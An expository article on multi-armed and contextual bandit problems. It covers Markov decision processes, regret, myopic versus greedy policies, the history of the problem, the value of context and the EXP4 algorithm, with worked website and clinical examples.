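# Multi-armed and contextual bandits: decision problems in which actions do not change future states

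## What a bandit problem is

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs. Each choice brings a reward and some information but does not change the situations the chooser faces later. A doctor who chooses one of several drugs for each patient in a long series of unrelated patients faces roughly this problem, as does a website that chooses an advertisement for each visitor. Statisticians began studying bandit problems in the first half of the twentieth century, and they are now also a standard subject in operations research, economics and computer science. Computer scientists treat them as the simplest case of reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from rewards how to act over a sequence of decisions.

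The problem has two main versions. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent (the person or program that chooses) knows only the results of its earlier choices. In a contextual bandit, the agent also observes something about the current case before it chooses, such as a patient's age, and can fit the choice to the case. Both are special cases of a more general decision problem in which actions can change future states.

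### The general decision problem

In the general problem, an agent is in some state at each step. The state consists of the features of the situation that affect rewards and what happens next. The agent takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to the next state. The reward is a number that measures how good the immediate result was. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

Both the reward and the next state can be random. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that one can always enlarge the state until this condition holds. For example, if a reader's reaction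 depends on the last three articles she saw, the state can include those three articles.

The agent looks for the policy with the greatest expected sum of rewards over a horizon, the number of steps for which it counts the consequences of an action. Many authors replace a sharp cutoff with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. Murphy interprets γ = 1 − 1/T as describing an agent that expects to last on the order of T steps, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps.

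An agent that knows all the transition probabilities and expected rewards can in principle calculate the best policy before it starts. Bandit problems are mostly of interest when the agent does not know these values and so has to learn while it acts.

### One website, three problems

Suppose a website shows each visitor one article at the top of its front page, and a click counts as a reward of 1 and no click as 0. The figures that follow are illustrative.

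Suppose first that the site's software has no information about its visitors. It can show a football article, a recipe or a political column, which on average draw clicks from 5, 4 and 2 percent of visitors. Showing the recipe to one visitor does not change the click rates for the next. The state never changes, so this is an MDP with a single state, which is called a multi-armed bandit. Each action is called an arm.

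Suppose the software now records where each visitor came from. A third of them arrive from a sports forum. They click on football 9 percent of the time and on the recipe 2 percent. The others click on football 3 percent of the time and on the recipe 5 percent. Both groups click on the column 2 percent of the time, and the averages over all visitors are the same as before. The state now varies from visit to visit, but the site's choices do not affect who arrives next. A state that the agent observes before choosing, and that its actions do not influence, is called a context, and the problem is a contextual bandit.

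In a bandit problem, the transition probabilities do not depend on the action. Murphy's definition is P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′), which makes each context independent of both the previous context and the action. A weaker condition, P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s), lets each context depend on the previous one, so that forum traffic can come in waves on match days. This dependence makes the mathematics of learning harder, but the agent still has no influence on which contexts it meets.

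The same website can become a general MDP when visitors return. Suppose a regular reader sees one article a day, and if she misses a day she never comes back. If the site shows her a gossip item, she clicks with probability 0.10 and returns the next day with probability 0.5. If it shows her a long report, she clicks with probability 0.07 and returns with probability 0.9. The choice of article now affects whether she moves from the state "regular" to the state "gone". The gossip item is better over a one-day horizon but much worse over her whole time on the site. If the site always shows her gossip, she stays an average of two days and clicks 0.2 times, compared with ten days and 0.7 clicks if it always shows her reports.

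Which of these problems a website has depends on its readers. Recording more features does not settle the question and can mislead. The site a visitor came from is a context in the sense just defined. The number of articles she has already read on this website may not be one, even though it looks like one, because the website's earlier choices may have helped determine it.

### Bandit feedback and regret

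Langford and Zhang defined the contextual bandit problem in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2007). In each round, a context x and a reward for each of k arms are drawn together at random. The agent observes x, picks an arm, and sees only that arm's reward, which is called bandit feedback. Under full feedback, the agent would see all k rewards. A weather forecaster gets full feedback because, once she knows whether it rained, she can work out how any other forecast would have scored. A website that shows a visitor a recipe gets bandit feedback because it never finds out whether that visitor would have clicked on a football story. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who observes the effects of the treatments she prescribes but not of those she withholds, so her decisions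 shape the data from which she learns.

The usual measure of how well an agent copes with this is regret, the expected reward lost compared with some stated benchmark. For a multi-armed bandit the benchmark is normally the best single arm. If that arm has expected reward μ* and the agent plays T rounds,

regret = T · μ* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r₁ to r_T are the rewards the agent collects and E stands for the expected value. For a contextual bandit the benchmark is normally the best policy in some class, where each policy assigns an arm to every context.

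Regret depends on the policy used as the benchmark. Over 10,000 visitors, a site that shows everyone the football article gets an average of 500 clicks, and its regret against the best single article is zero. The best policy that uses the visitor's origin shows the football article to forum readers and the recipe to everyone else, and gets an average of 633 clicks. Against that policy, the site's regret is 133 clicks.

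The word "horizon" has two meanings in this literature. Work on bandits often uses "time horizon" for T, the number of rounds played, which may be in the millions. "Horizon" can also mean the number of steps over which an action has consequences, which is one in a bandit problem. Langford and Zhang use this second sense when they regard reinforcement learning with a horizon of one as essentially the same setting as theirs.

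### Where the problems and their names came from

The idea of using early results to guide later trials goes back at least to medical statistics between the wars. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, developed a way to calculate from two small samples the probability that one unknown rate is higher than another. He had samples under different treatments in mind and offered the calculation as an aid to planning further research.

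Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the general problem without citing Thompson. Until shortly before then, statistical theory had dealt with samples whose size and composition the experimenter fixed in advance. Robbins asked how to draw observations one at a time from two populations to maximize the expected sum of the observations. In his example, the populations are two coins of unknown bias, and each head earns a dollar.

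Robbins first examined a simple rule: stay with a coin after heads, switch after tails. If the coins come up heads 60 and 40 percent of the time, the rule earns a long-run average of 52 cents a toss by his formula, compared with 50 cents for picking a coin at random and 60 for knowing the better coin. For the least favourable pair of coins, the rule loses about 17 cents a toss. Robbins described this loss as "due to ignorance", and later writers would call it regret per round. He then showed that the loss can be eliminated in the limit by tossing each coin at fixed but increasingly rare times and otherwise tossing the coin with the better record.

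A biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) lists multi-armed bandits among the research areas that Robbins created between 1951 and 1956, but the word "bandit" does not appear in his paper. It comes from "one-armed bandit", casino slang for a slot machine, which has a lever for an arm and takes the player's money. A gambler who faces a row of these machines with different, unknown payout rates has to try several to find the best, and pays for every trial. The problem is therefore called a multi-armed bandit, and an action is called an arm. Statisticians also kept "one-armed bandit" as a technical term for a choice between two options, one of which has a known reward distribution.

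In 1979, Michael Woodroofe added a context, which statisticians call a covariate, to this one-armed problem. Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2009), in *Woodroofe's One-Armed Bandit Problem Revisited*, credit him with the first treatment of this kind. In his model, the familiar arm gives a known reward, which can be set to zero. The other gives X − θ plus random noise, where X is a number the agent sees before each choice and θ is an unknown constant. An agent who knew θ would choose the uncertain arm whenever X exceeded θ. In a clinical trial, X might be the severity of a patient's illness. Woodroofe found some of his results mildly surprising, including that the approximate solution is simpler with the extra information than without it.

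Computer scientists came to a similar problem from the study of memory and learning. *Associative Search Network* (1981) describes a memory system that receives an input and searches for the output with the highest external payoff, without a teacher to supply the right answer. The input serves as the context, and the search is "associative" because the system must link each input with its own best output.

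In 2007, contextual bandits still had no settled name. Langford and Zhang, who were working on matching advertisements to web pages, listed "associative reinforcement learning" and "bandits with side information" as alternatives, and the conference listed their paper as *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Multi-armed Bandits with Side Information*. The theory of exploration has since matured. Foster and Rakhlin consider it essentially complete for problems with one decision per round, at least for the worst-case questions they study, and place problems that unfold over many steps at the frontier of research.

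### Myopic policies and greedy learners

The terms "myopic" and "greedy" are easy to confuse in this literature because both describe a kind of short-sightedness. A myopic policy maximises the expected immediate reward and ignores later rewards. A greedy learner always takes the action with the best current estimate and never deliberately explores, which would mean trying an action to learn from the result.

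Suppose the website's owners know every figure in the gossip example exactly, so they have nothing left to learn. A myopic policy still shows gossip and soon loses the reader, because it ignores how its actions change future states.

Suppose the site that has no information about its visitors does not know the click rates either. It has shown each of the three articles 20 times and recorded one click on the recipe and none on the others. A greedy learner that estimates each rate by the average so far will show the recipe from then on. The recipe's average can fall but never reach zero, while the other two averages stay at zero because the learner never shows those articles again. Football is in fact the best article. Such bad luck is common, since an article with a 5 percent click rate gets no clicks in 20 showings more than a third of the time. The learner's choices do not affect any future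 state, but it still goes wrong because it has too little data.

An agent can be greedy without being myopic, and vice versa. Software that plans a month ahead for each reader but relies on its current estimates and never tests them is greedy but not myopic. Software that shows a random article to one visitor in twenty, and otherwise tries to maximize today's clicks, explores but is myopic because it ignores whether readers return.

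Published usage is looser than this. Murphy calls an agent "too greedy" if its discount factor is too small and "myopic" if its discount factor is zero, so both words describe how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Goldenshluger and Zeevi use "myopic" for the rule that treats the current estimate of θ as its true value, but a learner that follows this rule is greedy.

The two terms overlap because an agent's belief state, its probability distribution over the unknown facts, changes with every informative reward even if nothing else in the world does. One can treat the belief state as part of the state of a larger MDP, as Murphy does. Actions do change later states in that MDP, so refusing to explore is a form of myopia. The terms differ in meaning only if one keeps the state of the world separate from the agent's beliefs about it. Under that separation, an agent that already knows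 the expected rewards of a bandit problem loses nothing by being myopic, since none of its actions change future states.

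## Why the immediate reward is enough when actions leave future states alone

An agent that plans ahead has to weigh the reward an action brings now against the situation it leads to. In a bandit problem, the actions differ only in the reward. The Bellman equation, the standard identity for sequential decisions, makes this precise. Let r(s, a) be the expected immediate reward of action a in state s, and let V(s) be the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that the agent can collect from state s onward. If the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards, it can expect

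Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a],

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The best action in s is the one with the largest Q(s, a), and V(s) is that largest value.

The second term is an average of V over the possible next states:

E[V(s′) | s, a] = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′.

The action enters this sum only through the transition probabilities. Suppose the next state does not depend on the action, so that P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s). The sum becomes Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′), which is the same number for every action. Call it c(s). Then

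Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ c(s).

Adding the same amount to every action's value does not change how the actions rank, so the action with the largest Q also has the largest r. The myopic policy is therefore optimal for any discount factor, provided the agent already knows the expected rewards.

The agent also never has to compute V, since it only compares the immediate rewards in the current state. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that in a general MDP, finding the best action takes computation even when the agent knows the immediate outcome of every action in every state.

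With two actions, the same result takes the form of a threshold. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, derived it for a phone app that decides twice a day whether to send a user a message about brushing their teeth. Write 1 for sending and 0 for not sending. Sending is better exactly when

r(s, 1) − r(s, 0) > η(s), where η(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, 0] − γ E[V(s′) | s, 1].

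The quantity η(s) is the future value that the app gives up by sending a message. In a contextual bandit, it is zero. Trella and colleagues expected frequent messages to tire users, which would make η(s) positive. They kept a bandit algorithm but subtracted a penalty from a message's reward when the user had recently received many. The penalty is a crude approximation of η(s) that lets the algorithm partly account for the future while still comparing only immediate rewards.

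### A reader who is engaged or bored

Suppose a news site can tell whether a reader is engaged or bored at each visit. Clickbait earns a reward of 1.0 from an engaged reader and 0.2 from a bored one. A useful article earns 0.9 and 0.3. The myopic policy shows clickbait when the reader is engaged and the useful article when she is bored.

If both states are equally likely at every visit, whatever the site showed before, the myopic policy earns an average of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 per round. Always showing the useful article earns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. This problem is a contextual bandit, and no policy does better than the myopic one.

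Now suppose that the useful article makes the reader engaged at the next visit with probability 0.9, and clickbait does so with probability 0.1. The immediate rewards are the same as before, so the myopic policy is the same too. To find what it earns, let p be the share of visits at which the reader is engaged in the long run. This share has to reproduce itself from one visit to the next. Under the myopic policy, an engaged reader sees clickbait and stays engaged with probability 0.1, while a bored reader sees the useful article and becomes engaged with probability 0.9. So

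p = 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p),

which gives 1.8p = 0.9 and p = 0.5. The policy again earns 0.65 a round. If the site always shows the useful article, the reader is engaged with probability 0.9 after every visit, so p = 0.9 and the average reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The same calculation for the two remaining policies completes the comparison.

| Policy | Reward per round if articles do not affect mood | Reward per round if they do | Share of visits engaged if they do |
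| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic: clickbait when engaged, useful when bored | 0.65 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Always useful | 0.60 | 0.84 | 90% |
| Always clickbait | 0.60 | 0.28 | 10% |
| Useful when engaged, clickbait when bored | 0.55 | 0.55 | 50% |

The Bellman equation shows where the myopic policy goes wrong. Suppose the site will show the useful article at every later visit. The reader then has a 0.9 chance of being engaged after each of those visits, so starting the next visit engaged rather than bored adds only the difference in that visit's reward, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Showing clickbait to an engaged reader now adds 0.1 to the immediate reward but lowers her chance of being engaged next time by 0.8, which reduces expected discounted future reward by 0.8 × 0.6 × γ = 0.48γ. The useful article is therefore better whenever γ exceeds about 0.21. On Murphy's reading of the discount factor, that corresponds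 to a horizon of only about 1.3 steps.

The myopic policy is optimal when actions do not affect future states, but it can also be optimal when they affect them weakly. Suppose the useful article raises the chance of engagement to 0.5 + δ and clickbait lowers it to 0.5 − δ. By the same algebra, the myopic policy earns 0.65 whatever δ is, and always showing the useful article earns 0.60 + 0.6δ. This second policy is better only when δ exceeds 1/12, the value at which the chances of engagement are about 58 and 42 percent. For smaller positive δ, the site does not strictly face a bandit problem, but it loses nothing in the long run by treating it as one.

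When the influence is strong, more data does not correct the error. A learner that assumes a bandit problem will eventually estimate all four rewards exactly and still settle on the myopic policy, which earns 0.65. Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022) point out more generally, in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*, that a contextual bandit algorithm will never learn the optimal policy in most MDPs. In this example the site's averages would not reveal the error, because the myopic policy earns the same average reward and finds the reader engaged half the time whether or not the articles affect her mood. The difference is in the order of the visits, since her mood changes from one visit to the next nine times out of ten if the articles do affect it.

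### How independent the next state has to be

Some authors require more of a bandit problem than that actions do not influence states. The derivation above used the condition P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s), which Zhang and colleagues take as their definition of a contextual bandit. In *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs*, Zanette and Brunskill (2018) adopt Murphy's stricter condition that each context is drawn independently of the previous state and action, which they write as p(s′ | s, a) = μ(s′).

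*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a contextual bandit as an MDP with a horizon of one. Each episode starts in a state drawn from a fixed distribution and ends after a single action. This definition agrees with the strict one because each new episode draws its state afresh, whatever the earlier actions were. But a horizon of one can also describe an algorithm, and Gazi and colleagues find it confusing that the field uses the same names for environments and for the algorithms used in them. If the news site ran a horizon-one algorithm, its articles would still affect the reader's mood.

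Foster and Rakhlin take the sequence of contexts as given and let it be arbitrary. They assume only that the reward has a fixed distribution for each combination of context and action.

The myopic policy is optimal if actions do not influence contexts, and the proof does not need the Bellman equation. Without that influence, the probability of meeting context s in round t is the same under every policy. The expected total reward is then a sum with one term for each round and context, and each term depends only on the action the agent takes there. The agent therefore maximises the sum by maximising each term separately. This holds whether the contexts are drawn independently, come in waves or follow a fixed list.

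Foster and Rakhlin's guarantees hold even if the contexts adapt to the learner's past behaviour, but they are then less meaningful than they seem. The benchmark is the best action in each context that actually occurred, so it doesn't include the benefit of bringing about better contexts. On the site whose articles affect the reader's mood, the myopic policy has zero regret, although it earns only 0.65 a round. Always showing the useful article earns 0.84 a round but has a regret of 0.09, because the reader is engaged on nine visits in ten and clickbait would have earned 0.1 more on each of them. Low regret is therefore a sign of a good policy only if the learner's actions don't affect which contexts occur. Foster and Rakhlin regard control over the sequence of contexts as what separates reinforcement learning from contextual bandits.

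Some results do need fresh draws. One concerns linear contextual bandits, where each option is a list of d numbers and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights. The context is the set of options available in that round. Earlier work reduced this problem to one in which the set of options never changes. For each possible guess at the weights, the reduction takes the option that looks best in each context and averages these options over all contexts. The averages form a fixed set of options for an ordinary linear bandit algorithm. In each round, the agent plays the available option that looks best under the algorithm's current guess, then reports the reward to the algorithm as if it came from the corresponding average.

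When contexts are drawn independently, the reported reward is correct on average, because the history carries no information about today's context. If contexts depend on one another, the history does carry such information, and the reported rewards are biased. Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, fixed the reduction by withholding each reward from the algorithm for a number of rounds proportional to log T / (1 − β), where T is the total number of rounds and β measures how slowly the dependence between contexts fades. By the time the algorithm learns from a reward, that dependence is nearly gone. For a reader who keeps her mood from one visit to the next with probability 0.9, β is 0.8, and over 10,000 visits the delay is at least 47 rounds.

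With this delay, and if the influence of past contexts fades quickly enough, Buyukkalayci and colleagues obtain regret of the same order as for a fixed set of options. Their problem is formally an MDP, so general MDP methods also apply. They argue that the guarantees for those methods are too pessimistic here, because they account for learning transitions that the agent cannot influence.

### What a mistake costs

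Fresh draws also limit how much better one state can be than another. Zanette and Brunskill consider episodes of H rounds with expected rewards between 0 and 1. Let V_t(s) be the best expected total from round t to the end of the episode, starting in state s. If the next state is a fresh draw from μ,

V_t(s) = max over a of r(s, a) + Σ μ(s′) V_{t+1}(s′).

The sum does not involve s, so it is the same for the best state and the worst, and it cancels when we subtract one equation from the other. The two states' values therefore differ only by the difference between their best immediate rewards, which is at most 1. On the news site with fresh draws, an engaged reader is worth 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 more than a bored one, however many visits remain. In a general MDP, the values of two states can differ by as much as H. For example, over 100 visits, a reader who would click every time is worth 100, while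 a reader who has left for good is worth 0.

Zanette and Brunskill explain the bound by noting that a mistake affects only the immediate reward and cannot lead the agent into a run of bad states. Strictly, though, the loss from a mistake differs from the gap between states. Taking action a in state s loses V(s) − Q(s, a). When the next state does not depend on the action, the future terms cancel, leaving the best immediate reward in s minus r(s, a). One mistake therefore loses at most one reward, even under the weaker condition, where contexts depend on one another.

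The gap in value between states grows under the weaker condition. Suppose the reader keeps her mood with probability 0.9 whatever the site shows. Being engaged now makes her more likely to be engaged at the next several visits, so the gap becomes 0.7 / (1 − 0.8γ), or about 3.4 for γ = 0.99. But showing the wrong article still lowers the site's expected total reward by only 0.1 in either mood, because the choice of article doesn't affect her mood at later visits.

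Zanette and Brunskill use the bound on the gap to show that an algorithm built for general MDPs can nearly match the best bandit algorithms if the problem turns out to be a bandit. They also need the fixed distribution of contexts to ensure that every context keeps coming back whatever the agent does, so that the agent goes on collecting data about it. Their guarantee weakens as the rarest context becomes rarer.

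### The assumption as a causal graph

One can also express the bandit assumption as a statement about causes. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe each kind of problem by a set of equations that give every variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise, ε. In a contextual bandit there are two:

a = π(x, ε) and y = r(x, a, ε′),

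where x is the context, a the action, π the policy and y the reward. No equation has x on its left-hand side, so nothing in the model causes it. Such a variable is exogenous. For an MDP, the same two equations apply at each step with the state in place of x, and there is a third,

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_t, ε″),

which makes the new state an effect of the action. If one draws the equations as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the MDP has an arrow from the action to the next state and the contextual bandit does not.

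Whether the arrow is present can depend on how much of the world the graph covers. Bottou and colleagues worked on the system that places advertisements on Bing's search results pages. Their model of a single page starts from the user's intent and the stock of available advertisements, both exogenous, and ends with clicks and revenue. Within one page, no arrow leads back to the user's intent. But if one joins the graphs for successive pages served to the same user, the advertisements and clicks on one page affect the intent behind the next query. Each page adds little to these effects, which become measurable only as they accumulate over weeks.

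Bottou and colleagues treat pages as separate trials by assuming that the exogenous variables are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution. They call this an isolation assumption and warn that it is true only up to a point. They recommend tracking other measures alongside revenue, such as human ratings of the advertisements' relevance, because a system can easily raise revenue in ways that leave its users less satisfied.

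Isolation is a stronger condition than the myopic policy needs. Bottou and colleagues note that users and advertisers both worry about their budgets near the end of the month, which makes intent and advertisements on neighbouring pages resemble each other. This resemblance violates independence, but it does not make any action affect a later context.

The graph also helps prevent a natural misreading of data, in which clickbait seems to keep readers engaged even though it has no effect. If the site runs the myopic policy for the reader who keeps her mood with probability 0.9 whatever she sees, its records will show an engaged visit after clickbait 90 percent of the time and after a useful article only 10 percent of the time. This difference arises because the reader's present mood determines both which article she sees and how she is likely to feel next time. Measuring the effect of an article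 requires comparing different articles shown to readers in the same mood, which is why the definition used by Zhang and colleagues conditions on the current state. The myopic policy never produces the data for that comparison, since it shows only one kind of article in each mood.

### States that the agent controls only in part

In many problems, actions influence some features but not others. For example, a message from a fitness app may annoy a user, but it cannot change the weather. Zhang and colleagues use this example and propose testing for influence only on the features that actions might plausibly affect.

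*Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* gives such a mixture a formal definition. In the model of *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (2026), the agent observes a controlled state x and a context z. The next controlled state depends on x, z and the action, while the next context is a fresh draw. The Bellman equation then becomes

Q(x, z, a) = r(x, z, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, z, a) W(x′), summed over x′,

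where W(x′) is the value of the controlled state x′ averaged over all contexts. The agent has to plan, but it needs only one number for each controlled state, however many contexts there are. It still has to look at the current context before acting, because z affects both the reward and where the action leads.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) studies the case in which the uncontrolled features follow a process of their own. The present context then helps to predict later ones, so the agent can no longer average it out of the future term. Suppose the news site's articles affect the reader's mood, and busy news days tend to come in runs. The site cannot cause a busy day, but when one is likely tomorrow, it may be worth giving up some clicks today to have an engaged reader then.

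## What context adds to a multi-armed bandit

In a contextual bandit, unlike a multi-armed bandit, the agent knows the current context and the contexts of all past rounds before each choice. It still sees only the reward of the action it chooses. Context therefore helps only if the agent uses it to choose, as when a doctor gives different patients different drugs.

### The value of context

Let r(x, a) be the expected reward of arm a in context x, and let E stand for the average over contexts. An agent that knows these expected rewards and sees the context can earn E[max over a of r(x, a)] per round. An agent that knows them but does not see the context can do no better than the arm with the best average, which earns max over a of E[r(x, a)]. The value of context is the difference:

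value of context = E[max over a of r(x, a)] − max over a of E[r(x, a)].

This value is never negative. In every context, the best arm for that context earns at least as much as any fixed arm b, so averaging over contexts shows that E[max over a of r(x, a)] is at least E[r(x, b)]. This holds for every b, including the arm with the best average. The value is zero only if one arm is at least as good as every other in all the contexts that occur.

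As an example, take two equally common types of patient and two treatments with these probabilities of success:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Treatment B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Better treatment for each type | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

The best single arm is treatment A, with a success rate of 0.55. The best policy gives treatment A to type 1 patients and treatment B to type 2 patients, with a success rate of 0.70. The value of context is the difference, 0.15. All of it comes from the type 2 patients, who are half of the total and whose success rate rises by 0.3 when they switch from A to B.

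The value of context depends on the mix of patients. If 90 percent were type 1, it would be 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. It peaks at about 0.17 when 43 percent are type 1, because the two treatments then do equally well on average.

A context can predict rewards very well without helping to choose an action. If treatment B succeeded with only 20 percent of type 2 patients, treatment A would be the better choice for both types. Knowing a patient's type would help the doctor predict the outcome, but it wouldn't change her choice of treatment. An unreliable test can be equally unhelpful. In the original example, a test that identifies the type correctly 80 percent of the time adds 0.08 expected successes per patient, but one that is right 55 percent of the time adds none, because treatment A is then the better choice whatever the result. The test improves the expected outcome only when its accuracy exceeds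 4/7, or about 57 percent.

### No regret, and still 0.15 behind

A learner that ignores the patient's type can have no regret against the best single arm and still fall short of the best policy, like the website that showed everyone the football article. Once it has settled on treatment A, it averages 0.15 fewer successes per patient than the best policy, or 150 fewer per thousand patients. More data does not help, because its estimates of the treatments' overall success rates, 0.55 and 0.50, are already correct.

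*Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Known Reward Functions* (2016) compares two ways of using UCB1, a standard algorithm that favours arms with a high average reward or few trials. Regret grows in proportion to time when a single copy of UCB1 ignores contexts, but only with the logarithm of time when each context has its own copy.

Against the best arm, by contrast, a learner that has found the best policy has negative regret, −0.15 per round.

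### What it costs to learn more averages

Seeing more features can't hurt an agent that already knows r(x, a), because it can ignore them, but they make r(x, a) harder to learn. Let S be the number of contexts and A the number of arms (as distinct from treatment A). An agent that uses context has to learn SA averages instead of A, so each average gets a smaller share of the data.

A rough argument gives the size of the loss. If an agent tries A arms equally often over T rounds, each arm gets T/A trials, and the error in its average is of order √(A/T). The agent cannot reliably distinguish arms that differ by less than this. In the worst case the arms differ by about that much, so choosing wrongly loses about √(A/T) in each of T rounds, or √(AT) in total. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) attributes regret of this order to an algorithm called MOSS. Auer,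 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. Their lower bound holds even when each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, according to *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010).

If S equally common contexts each have their own learner, each learner plays T/S rounds and has regret of order √(AT/S), so the total regret is of order √(SAT). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives an upper bound of √(2SAT ln A) for running a separate copy of the EXP3 algorithm in each context, and a lower bound of order √(SAT) when the rounds are divided fairly evenly among the contexts.

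The total is smaller when some contexts are more common than others. It is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the contexts' shares of the rounds, which equals √S only when all the shares are equal. For 100 equally common contexts, the sum is 10. If one context accounts for 99 percent of the rounds and the other 99 split the rest equally, the sum is about 2.

These bounds give a rule of thumb for when context starts to pay. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner that uses context in the two-type example collects about 0.70T − √(SAT), and one that ignores it collects about 0.55T − √(AT). The first is ahead once

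T > A(√S − 1)² / 0.15².

With two treatments and two types, the threshold is about 15 patients. Suppose instead that the doctor cannot see the type but knows which of 100 clinics referred the patient. Half the clinics send only type 1 patients and half send only type 2, and she does not know which are which. The value of context is still 0.15, but she now has to learn 200 averages instead of four, so the threshold rises to about 7,200 patients.

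The thresholds are crude because they rest on worst-case bounds. If the true regrets are c times as large, both thresholds grow by a factor of c². Using the constant in the EXP3 bound, for example, raises them to about 21 and 10,000, but their ratio stays at about 470. A more direct calculation also suggests that the figure for the clinics is sensible. It allows 72 patients per clinic, or 36 on each treatment, which gives a standard error of about 0.11 for the difference between two success rates. The true differences, 0.3 and 0.4, are well above that.

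Working out that there are only two kinds of clinic lowers the doctor's regret bound when there are many treatments, but not when there are two. *Optimal Online Regret for Context-Lumpable Bandits* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) studies contexts that fall into r unknown groups, where every arm has the same expected reward throughout a group. Its algorithm has regret of order √(r(S + A)T) up to logarithmic factors, which matches a known lower bound. For 100 clinics, two groups and two treatments, r(S + A) is 204, while SA, the corresponding quantity for learning each clinic separately, is 200. The grouping doesn't help here because sorting a clinic into its group is the same task as finding out which treatment suits it. With 50 treatments, r(S + A) is 300 and SA is 5,000, so the regret bound falls by a factor of about four, because results from one clinic can rule out poor treatments for the others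 in its group.

### Policy classes and EXP4

Realistic problems have far more than 100 contexts. A medical record with 20 yes-or-no entries can take more than a million forms, which by the rule of thumb puts the threshold at about 93 million patients. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) points out that with separate learners, what the agent learns in one context does not help it in another. No method can avoid this without some link between contexts. According to *Contextual Bandits with Cross-learning* (2018), when there are enough contexts, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

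One way to link contexts is to measure the agent's regret only against the best policy in a chosen class of N policies. The agent could treat each policy as an arm and run an ordinary bandit algorithm, but its regret would then be of order √(NT), and N is often huge. EXP4, an algorithm by Auer and colleagues, does much better by using each result to evaluate many policies at once.

EXP4 keeps a weight for every policy. When a context arrives, each policy recommends an arm, and EXP4 picks an arm with probability equal to the total weight of the policies that recommend it. The two-type example has four possible policies: treatment A for everyone, treatment B for everyone, the right treatment for each type, and the wrong treatment for each type. Each starts with weight 1/4. If the first patient is type 1, two of the four policies recommend treatment A, so EXP4 gives it with probability 1/2.

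Suppose treatment A fails, which counts as a loss of 1. EXP4 divides this loss by the probability with which it chose A, 1/2, and adds the result, 2, to the total estimated loss of both policies that recommended A. The other two policies' totals stay the same. The division makes the estimates correct on average, because EXP4 observes the result of an arm it picks half the time in only half the rounds. Each policy's new weight is proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is its total estimated loss so far and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

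Each patient provides evidence about every policy that would have chosen the same treatment. With A arms, T patients and N policies, the regret is of order √(AT ln N). The noise in the estimates depends on the number of arms, and the number of policies affects the regret only through its logarithm.

Suppose that one of the 20 yes-or-no entries in the earlier record reveals the patient's type, and that we consider only policies that look at no more than one entry. Each entry allows two policies that depend on it, and two more policies treat everyone alike, so N = 42 and ln N is about 3.7. Replacing the million contexts in the formula with this number lowers the threshold from 93 million patients to about 77.

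If the class contains every possible policy, then N = A^S and ln N = S ln A. The bound becomes √(SAT ln A), which separate learners also achieve, so any advantage of EXP4 comes from restricting the class. The class of policies that choose the same arm in every context has N = A, and its best policy is to play the best single arm.

A small policy class therefore carries the same risk as the best-arm benchmark. Suppose a patient is type 1 when exactly one of two entries is "yes", and each entry is independently "yes" half the time. Neither entry alone gives any information about the type. The best of the 42 policies succeeds only 55 percent of the time, so a learner with no regret against the class again falls 0.15 per round short of the best policy overall.

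The log N factor in the EXP4 bound is nearly unavoidable. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives a lower bound that is smaller than the EXP4 bound by a factor of only about √(log A), and *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025) closed the remaining gap. The best possible worst-case regret is of order √(AT log(N/A)), slightly below the original EXP4 bound.

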